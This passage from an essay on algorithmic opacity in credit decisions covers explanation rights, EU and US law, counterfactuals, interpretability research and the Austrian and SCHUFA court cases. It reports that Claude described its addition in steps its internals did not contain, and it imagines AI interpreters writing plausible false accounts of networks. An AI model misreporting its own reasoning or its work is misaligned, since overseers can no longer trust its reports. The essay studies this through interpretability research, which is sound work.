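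They adapt this scheme from Burrell's. They accept that secrecy and lack of expertise cause trouble, but point out that both also arise without machine learning, since a bank manager can keep his reasons secret. Inscrutability is close to opacity by scale. A nonintuitive model poses a different problem, because a person can know exactly how it produced an output and still not see why that should count for or against anyone.

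Selbst and Barocas say a model is easier to follow if its output changes at a steady rate with its inputs, increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction, small changes never cause jumps, and there are few inputs. A model can lack one of these properties without being inscrutable. The scorecard is easy to follow even though it jumps by 60 points at an income of 30,000. This fits Søgaard's finding that only size was enough by itself to make a model inscrutable.

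Their example of a nonintuitive rule, borrowed from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, is a marketer choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Burrell's spam filter has the same problem on a small scale, because its weight for "our" does not explain why the word should suggest spam.

Critics often blame such rules on correlation and want models to use only causes. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help, because the causes of human behavior can be just as strange. A person's mood, sleep and last meal may all affect what they do.

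They conclude that removing inscrutability is necessary but not sufficient for judging whether a rule is a fair basis for a decision. Intuition can pick out rules that are obviously good or bad, but machine learning is most valuable when it finds real patterns that nobody would have guessed. For rules based on those patterns, they want documentation of how developers built the model, including the options the developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. Like the design records Kroll demands, this documentation would give the applicant little she could use.

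### Why anyone is owed a reason

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions with power over them. The right protects their interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to pursue their own aims within such institutions and to hold the institutions to account, and they can't do either well without knowing how the institutions make decisions. This interest matters most when people cannot realistically avoid the institution.

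She concludes that institutions owe people explanations in terms of rules. A causal explanation connects the facts about a person to the decision, and a normative explanation gives the grounds for having the rule. The bank's causal explanation would be that a missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 80 points and left her below the cutoff. Its normative explanation might be that borrowers who have missed payments default more often. The applicant could dispute the first by showing that she made the payment, and the second by showing that 80 points is out of proportion to the risk.

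The argument is strongest for public benefits, because a person usually has nowhere else to apply. A refused borrower can try another bank, though other banks may consult the same false record and refuse her too.

The mechanism still matters under Vredenburgh's argument, because a causal explanation has to be true of the system that made the decision. But the explanation only needs to describe the system's rules, not its weights. If a bank's network had no rule short enough to state, the bank could not give such an explanation and might have to go back to a scorecard.

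### Justifying a credit score

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) wants lenders to use "justifiable" AI instead of explainable AI. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they can make for it. A chemist might get an idea from a dream but has to defend it with experiments.

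In Górski's view, technical methods such as LIME and SHAP belong to discovery, the process by which a decision is reached. People expect a judge to justify a verdict with facts, law and argument, not with a record of how his neurons fired or his mind wandered. A judge who consults an expert witness cannot just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to say that the score decided.

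He thinks a justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argues from them to the outcome. The bank might write that the applicant's credit record shows a missed payment in March, that its lending policy counts this heavily because borrowers who miss payments default more often, and that her other circumstances did not make up for it. She would see from the first statement that the record was wrong.

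The evidence that technical explanations fail people comes largely from lawyers. Górski cites research in which lawyers saw texts with the passages most relevant to an AI's classification marked, and were unsure what to make of them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, and collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. These studies are small and their participants have legal training, so they are only indirect evidence about loan applicants.

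Górski goes further and holds that consumers would still lack knowledge they could act on even if a company gave them its source code, weights and training data. That is plausible for the bank's network but not for its scorecard, because the applicant could see what to correct from the points table and her file.

### What the laws require

Three provisions of European Union law and one duty in American law give refused applicants some right to an explanation.

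| Provision | What the person can obtain | Status in December 2026 | Opacity it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, with its significance and expected consequences | In force | Secrecy |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A "clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness" | Applicable from 20 November 2026 | Secrecy and lack of expertise |
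| AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" | Applicable from 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 | Secrecy and lack of expertise |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B | The "specific reasons" for refusing credit | In force | Secrecy |

This GDPR right covers decisions that a system makes without a human, though the EU's highest court has extended it to scores that a lender relies on heavily. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

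The text does not define "logic". It could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to the full formula, as Górski notes of the similar wording in the Consumer Credit Directive. It could also mean how the model works in general or how it decided one case. These can differ, since a model might give half its weight to income overall while credit history decided a particular application. Guidance from the European data protection authorities, which State and colleagues quote, requires a lender that relies on a credit score to be able to explain the score and its rationale. Another part of Article 15 would be more useful to this applicant, because it entitles her to a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her.

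The right to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive is easier to invoke, because automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment. The directive also lets consumers give the lender their point of view. Górski argues that they can't do this effectively without arguments to answer, and so reads "explanation" as including a justification. That reading is reasonable, but it is not explicit in the text.

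The European Union postponed many of the AI Act's rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

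But the right applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk has been postponed, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts operators from the act if their system was already in use before the rules for high-risk systems start to apply and its design has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

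Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers it. Article 86 may matter more to people refused public benefits, whom that directive does not cover.

In the United States, lenders have had to give specific reasons for a refusal since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But under the official commentary, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable wording. The bank might list length of residence among its reasons because the scorecard awards points for it, although no number of years at her address would have got this applicant the loan.

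The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote in a 2022 circular that the duty applies in full to lenders that use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on guidance.

American credit law and the GDPR seem to target secrecy, since they apply equally to a bank that hides a short scorecard. Where they require clarity, they also target lack of expertise. Selbst and Barocas instead read them as aimed almost entirely at inscrutability, because a lender can comply by describing its rules. None of the four laws requires anyone to reduce opacity caused by scale, though a lender that cannot follow its own model may struggle to comply.

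### A counterfactual for the applicant

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have reversed the decision. Usually it is the smallest such change. If x is the applicant's file, f(x) its score and t the cutoff, the aim is to find the file x′ that is closest to x and satisfies

f(x′) ≥ t

The bank can search for x′ by submitting altered files and recording the outputs, so nobody has to open the model. For the applicant's file and the scorecard, closeness can simply mean the number of facts changed:

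| Change to the file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | Refuse |
| Income of 60,000 instead of 34,000 | 500 | Refuse |
| Five years at the address instead of two | 530 | Refuse |
| Both of these changes | 530 | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 580 | Lend |

The counterfactual is that she would have got the loan if her record had shown no missed payment. This is enough for her to contest the refusal, and she can understand it without seeing the points table.

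It would be less helpful if she really had missed the payment, since she could not go back and pay on time. Górski makes the same point with an applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to someone younger. Some methods therefore look only for changes a person can make, such as cancelling credit cards.

A refusal may also have more than one counterfactual. The three-neuron network would approve the applicant if she had no missed payment, or if she had an overdraft in addition to the missed payment. Each requires one change to her file, and the bank chooses which to tell her. If it tells her to open an overdraft, she may never learn about the false entry.

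### When a true counterfactual misleads

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correct counterfactual can still give bad guidance. In its example, a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account learns that she would get a loan if the account held $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

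Her plan depends on things the bank has not told her. She assumes that saving more than $14,000 would do no harm, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earning more. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice. These assumptions are true if the decision boundary, which separates accepted files from refused ones, is simple. But a complex model can have a jagged boundary with small pockets of acceptance, and its counterfactual may lie in one of them. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees.

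The three-neuron network is complex enough to cause the problem. Suppose the applicant opens an overdraft, as the bank advised, and then gets the false missed payment removed from her record. Her file now shows only an overdraft, so the network refuses her again. The advice was correct for her file at the time, but removing the missed payment, which should have helped her, made the advice wrong.

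Günther and colleagues prove that a person can learn nothing reliable about a model's behavior from a counterfactual unless it is stable in at least one of two ways. Either the decision stays favorable for files close to the counterfactual, or the same change also works for files close to the applicant's own. They propose that lenders issue an explanation card stating how far the advice holds. Their sample card, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change of job might.

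The applicant would learn from a card for the scorecard that, without the missed payment, the bank would lend to her if she earned more than 30,000, regardless of how long she had lived at her address. If she moved to a job paying 29,000, the bank would refuse her.

A card can show the applicant that a counterfactual is unstable, but it cannot make that counterfactual useful. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstanding. To fill in a card, the lender must analyse its own decision boundary. So a counterfactual doesn't require opening the model to the applicant, but somebody has to study the model before she can safely rely on the counterfactual.

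### Reasons that did not cause the refusal

A bank that only has to present good reasons can choose them after the decision. Suppose its network refused the applicant because she lives on a street where several past borrowers had defaulted. A clerk who has to justify the refusal finds the missed payment in her file and writes a convincing letter about it. The applicant gets the record corrected and reapplies, but the bank refuses her again. If most people on her street belong to one ethnic group, the letter may also have concealed unlawful discrimination.

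Górski's comparison with judges is less reassuring here. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from why he ruled as he did, but an appeal court can check whether the law and the facts support the verdict. A bank usually has more discretion. It could defend either lending to the applicant or refusing her, so a respectable reason for the refusal shows little about why it refused.

Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications in such letters from the applicant's file and the output of technical explanation methods. He warns that it might state falsehoods as facts, and proposes to support it with logical rules that express what experts know about how the scoring system works. This requires someone to understand the system. The technical explanations can also be unreliable, since Günther and colleagues cite research in which adversaries manipulated SHAP values and trained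 models to have unstable counterfactuals.

Supporters of the reasons view can accept all of this and still hold that the applicant needs a reason rather than a mechanism. The reason must be both good and true of the decision, and studying the model is a way to check that it is true. An auditor could start by resubmitting her file with the missed payment removed, which doesn't require opening the model. If the network refused her because of her street, it would refuse the altered file too, and this would show that the letter gave a false reason.

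Some false reasons would pass that test. Suppose the bank uses the three-neuron network and tells the applicant that the network treats signs of money trouble as signs of risk. If the auditor removes the missed payment from her file, the network approves the loan, as it would if the reason were true. But someone who knows what neuron B does can see that adding a second sign of trouble would also have got her the loan, so the bank has misdescribed its model. The auditor could also discover this by trying all four possible files, but a network with many inputs would have too many possible files to try.

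Inspecting the network could not show that a reason for refusing an applicant is good. If the inspection confirmed that the network had relied on her street, people would still have to decide whether a bank may do that. The inspection also could not reveal that an entry in her file was false.

How much of a learned algorithm the auditor needs to understand depends on the claim she is checking. She can confirm that the missed payment mattered by understanding only the part of the network that handles it. To rule out that the street mattered as well, she has to consider every route by which it could have affected the output, including through other facts associated with it.

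## How much of a learned algorithm has been recovered

Researchers have produced nearly complete accounts of some small networks, such as one that learned to add modulo 113. In large language models, they have explained many parts and some individual outputs, but never a whole model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

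Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the main teams in the field, has also changed its goal. It long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has spent the past year moving towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model never puts into words. The stated reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change is only weak evidence that full understanding is impossible.

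### What single neurons do

Neurons in language models once seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's activity as a few active features from a very long list.

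In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this detour was mostly unnecessary. He started the 2023 project and now blames its result largely on weak tools. He counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative outputs separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some apparent mixtures make sense given how they developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

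His colleagues at the company Goodfire ran more formal tests on a model with 35 billion weights (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description would be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. When the neuron was strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

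Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the fourth Gospel, two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

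A reader who knew what each neuron does would still have to learn how the neurons combine, as with A and B in the three-neuron lending network.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to read. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

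For each task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a target, and they fixed each removed part at its average activity. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the closing one.

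A different circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. If this account is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten symbols but only 0.02 over 100. When Gao and colleagues made the lists longer, the model did start closing nested lists wrongly, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that a mechanistic account can be right, because the account predicted a failure that nobody had seen.

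Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the strongest models. Interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose these circuits because they looked simple. A credit model is far smaller than a language model, so a bank might be able to afford the extra computing, but the experiments covered only Python code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks.

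### Tracing one output of Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model in commercial use reached a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the model's neurons do by using features that are easier to label. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
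2. Run it on the prompt. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, add an error term to make up the difference. Copy the model's attention, which determines which earlier words it draws on, without trying to explain it.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The strength of an arrow is a × w, where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the weight connecting the two.
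4. Remove the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the share of the behavior explained by about 20%.
5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the result by changing those features in the real model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a range of prompts. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete.

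The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the account covers a small fraction of the mechanism. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The error terms also hide how much the imitation misses. When Ameisen and colleagues left these terms out for a smaller model, the imitation chose the same next word as the original in half of the test cases.

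The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel routes. One estimates the total at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and works, in effect, as a memorised rule that 6 + 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is good but not exact.

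When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from written explanations and learned to add by a separate process. This is one example from an older model, but examining its internals revealed that a plausible explanation was unfaithful.

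### When a simpler tool does better

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, those concepts should be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activity, fitted to labelled examples. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 of different kinds, including tricks, absent from the training set, for evading safeguards.

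The linear probes were almost perfect on the new requests. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the reconstruction loses relevant information. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

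*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, likewise found no consistent advantage over simple methods. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind team that such tests do not measure what they seem to. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better detector, he argued, because the probe already has all the information it needs. His reply seems right about the comparison with probes, but it doesn't account for the lost information. A probe can also flag a request without showing how the model works, so its success does little to reduce opacity.

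### Several circuits for one behavior

More than one circuit can pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used a setting where every candidate explanation could be listed and checked. Several circuits reproduced the network's behavior with no error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal activity perfectly under interventions.

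A larger version of the lending network shows how this can happen. Besides A (at least one black mark) and B (both), suppose it has a neuron C for a missed payment without an overdraft, and a neuron D for an overdraft without a missed payment. The bank refuses the loan if

A − B + C + D ≥ 1

If an analyst forces C and D to 0, all the decisions stay the same, and she concludes that a second black mark cancels the first. If she forces A and B to 0 instead, the decisions still don't change, but she concludes that the network detects two separate kinds of applicant. Each account reproduces every decision but omits half of what the network does.

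The remedy here is to describe both pairs. This is harder in a large network because nobody can list all the candidates. Circuits can also depend on the examples researchers choose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with others that mean the same thing can produce a substantially different circuit.

Researchers in the field have recognised problems like these for some time. Smith and colleagues refer readers to a list of further faults in sparse autoencoders in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues. The newer survey by Barez and colleagues still lists several open questions: whether explanations are complete, whether they scale and generalise, whether a stand-in such as a transcoder represents the original, and whether an interpretation is true or merely fits the evidence.

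### Race and gender in a hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks tested interpretability on a decision closer to the applicant's in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked language models to decide which job candidates to interview. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women. The effect appeared in both commercial and open-weight models.

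They then looked inside for directions, patterns of activity that vary with a candidate's race or gender. If x is the model's activity on one application and u is a direction of length 1, the edit is roughly

x′ = x − (u · x)u + cu

The middle term removes the amount of the pattern that this candidate's file produced, and the last term adds the same amount, c, for every candidate. The directions came from simple artificial examples, but the edit also worked in the realistic settings. The gaps fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them, and the models largely kept their general performance.

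This made one part of the process transparent. It showed that the models carried information about race and gender in a form simple enough to locate, and that this information affected who got an interview. It did not show how the models weighed experience or qualifications, why a company description brought out the bias, or why a model rejected any particular candidate. A small gap also remained, and a model could still use other facts that differ between groups.

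Comparing interview rates was enough to discover the bias without interpretability. Looking inside the model added a repair and some evidence of the cause. This kind of partial knowledge may be more useful to a regulator than a complete circuit for closing quotation marks.

### Whether a short account stays faithful

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition that makes this question easier to answer. An explanation is faithful only relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and for each intervention it must satisfy

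|predicted effect − observed effect| ≤ ξ

The interventions must also resemble conditions in the model's training data. Whether an account is faithful also depends on the tolerance for error. Suppose an account of the bank's network predicts that deleting the missed payment will lower the network's risk estimate for the applicant by 8 percentage points, but the estimate falls by 7. The account is faithful if the tolerance is 2 points and unfaithful if it is half a point. An error of 1 point would be harmless for most applicants but could decide the outcome for someone close to the bank's limit.

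The best argument for short accounts is that they have already worked where sceptics might have expected them to fail. A few sentences describing the bracket circuit were enough to predict new mistakes. Neurons that seemed unreadable in 2023 now have descriptions that predict much of what they do. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the activity on any one input may be safe to leave out of an account.

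Lindsey and colleagues, however, concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe their model's mechanisms. Small omissions can also add up across inputs, because different activations are weak on each one. A fast reader would need about half a year of working days to read a 15-word sentence about each of a million neurons, and those sentences would not cover the connections. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, 2026) found that a small part of a model's computation can reproduce its most likely next words. A short account of a lending network might similarly be right about typical applicants but wrong about unusual ones, who may be the people who most need an explanation.

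On present evidence, mechanistic interpretability has reduced opacity by scale in large models but not removed it. To test how far it can go, researchers could give people accounts of different lengths for the same network and ask them to predict its decisions on new inputs, including some that an adversary chose to expose omissions in the accounts. If people predicted nearly all of these correctly from an account they could read in a day, the network's decisions would not be essentially opaque. If accuracy kept rising only with accounts too long for anyone to read, that would support essential epistemic opacity but not prove it, since someone might still find better concepts that allow a shorter account.

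### When an AI writes and checks the account

Much of this work already depends on AI. In *ADAG* (2026), one language model proposes labels for groups of features in a circuit and another scores them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling that Anthropic's researchers did by hand. Nobody has described a whole model, in large part because of a shortage of labor, which AI could remove. But people might then have a machine that understands the network without understanding it themselves.

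Humphreys defined opacity relative to an agent, so a network that is transparent to an AI can remain opaque to the person who owns it. The best argument that the network is no longer opaque to that person either is that people rarely check what they know for themselves. The applicant would learn how the scorecard works by reading the points table, without auditing the bank's software. If an AI with reliable methods gives her a true account that she can follow, she seems to know the network's algorithm in the same way.

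The best opposing argument is that she could not tell a true account from a plausible false one. Current AI interpreters give some grounds for this worry. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity of the largest models. But the descriptions also contain false claims about the model's input text, and the rate of these errors does not fall with training.

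Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, trained secret words into models and had AI interpreters try to recover them from the models' activity. The interpreters' stated confidence was not a useful signal of whether they were right, but agreement among 20 repeated answers was. Automated scores can also mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that, in many settings, autoencoder features from networks with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score alone does not show that anyone has recovered a learned algorithm.

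It seems best to judge the person's understanding of the network by what she can do without the AI's help. If she can use the account to predict the network's decisions and devise tests that would expose the account if it were wrong, the network is less opaque to her, whoever wrote the account. If she can only repeat the account and report that a second AI approved it, she has a reason to trust the network but does not understand it.

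This too could be tested, using networks into which the experimenters have built known algorithms. Some would contain a hidden rule, such as a penalty for living on a certain street. One AI would write true accounts of the algorithms, another would write convincing false ones, and people would try to tell them apart by running experiments of their own choosing. If they succeeded, the first AI would have made the network transparent to them. If only another AI could tell the accounts apart, the people would be trusting that AI to be reliable, as Durán and Formanek's scientists trust simulations they cannot survey. Those who think a reliable source is enough for knowledge would still say that these people know the algorithm, and no experiment could refute them. But under Humphreys's definition, people must know all the relevant elements. If those include the steps that show the account to be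 correct, the network would remain opaque to them.

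## What kept people refused credit or benefits from knowing why

Five documented cases show what stopped people from learning why a company or public body had decided against them or put them under suspicion. Two concern credit scores in Austria and Germany. The others concern home care in Arkansas and welfare fraud checks in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Four of the models were not neural networks, and the Austrian one probably wasn't either.

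### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

A mobile phone company refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman in Austria, identified in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the bureau told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

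Equal weights explain very little without the values they apply to. Suppose the bureau had rated her age at 90 out of 100, her occupation at 80 and her address at 10, and averaged these to get 60. She could know that all three counted equally without knowing that her address was the problem.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to tell her more. The bureau went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. That decision was final, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce it because they thought the bureau had already told CK enough, though it had added nothing since losing. She then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the bureau had to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

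- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the bureau gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, as when a scorecard treats all incomes above 30,000 alike

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of the scores that the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then test the bureau's account, because if two people had the same values but different scores, the bureau could not have described its rule correctly. But such a list contains other people's data.

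CK had good reason to want a test, because the information she received, including a score, suggested very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Either the bureau's account was wrong, or it described a different calculation from the one the phone company had used. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, considered the second possibility and held that CK could demand the profile the phone company had used, and that the bureau would have to explain why the two results differed. In Creel's terms, CK lacked run transparency, because she did not know which calculation had led to the refusal.

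The Court ruled that a person can require the firm to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The complexity of its system does not excuse a firm from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

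The expert's list was meant to let CK check the bureau's account, with help if she couldn't read a formula, while the Court's standard was meant to let her understand it. With only a counterfactual, she would have to trust that the bureau's account was true. The expert's concern was serious because that account already seemed to contradict CK's score.

The Court dealt with part of this problem in its ruling on trade secrets. A firm that claims a secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. So a judge can at least compare the explanation with the real calculation, much as Pasquale's trusted auditor would.

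The Court did not identify the type of model, but the references to equal weights, values and intervals suggest something like a scorecard, which the bureau presumably understood. The main obstacle was therefore secrecy. Lack of expertise was another, since even the Vienna court needed an expert to tell it what to ask for. Mechanistic interpretability would not have helped. Even if the bureau had used a neural network, CK would first have had to find out which calculation had led to the refusal, because studying the wrong one would not have explained it. The Court ruled more than five years after she had won a final decision, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

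Austrian courts have since limited who can use this right. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, considered a request from a person whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had ruled in the person's favor because companies may refuse a payment method based on such a score. The higher court annulled that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually used this score to make a decision.

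### SCHUFA and its weights

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, stores data on about 68 million people, almost every adult in the country. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, cites SCHUFA for that figure. Banks, phone companies and online shops ask SCHUFA for scores before they agree to a contract.

For years, a refused customer could not get an explanation from the bank or from SCHUFA. The bank referred her to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023 by ruling that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on its score. But the customer still had to prove that the lender had done so, as the lawyer Beata Hubrig explains in a commentary (Hubrig (2026), *Transparenz erst, wenn es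 wehtut*), and the customer could not see how the bank had used the score.

Four people sued SCHUFA after receiving letters from it in 2023. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the letters listed the stored data and every score that SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous 12 months. They also gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, but did not explain how SCHUFA arrived at those ratings or how much each type counted.

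A court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside the orders and sent all four cases back. The Dresden court had not properly checked whether SCHUFA's scores had led to any decision with serious consequences, and the right to an explanation arises only if there was such a decision.

SCHUFA won the appeals, but a good deal of the court's reasons were unfavourable to it. According to Rijo, a person who lost a contract because of her score can ask SCHUFA what lay behind its rating for each type of data and how much each rating counted. SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. Blasek (2025) explains in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* that in 2014 the same court had protected the formula, the weights and the comparison groups as trade secrets under an older data protection law. Nicolas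 (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the letters of 2023 would not be enough for anyone entitled to an explanation.

The court also made it easier to prove that a score mattered. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses the customer soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive. The customer would no longer need the company's internal records to prove it. Six regional appeal courts had demanded more proof.

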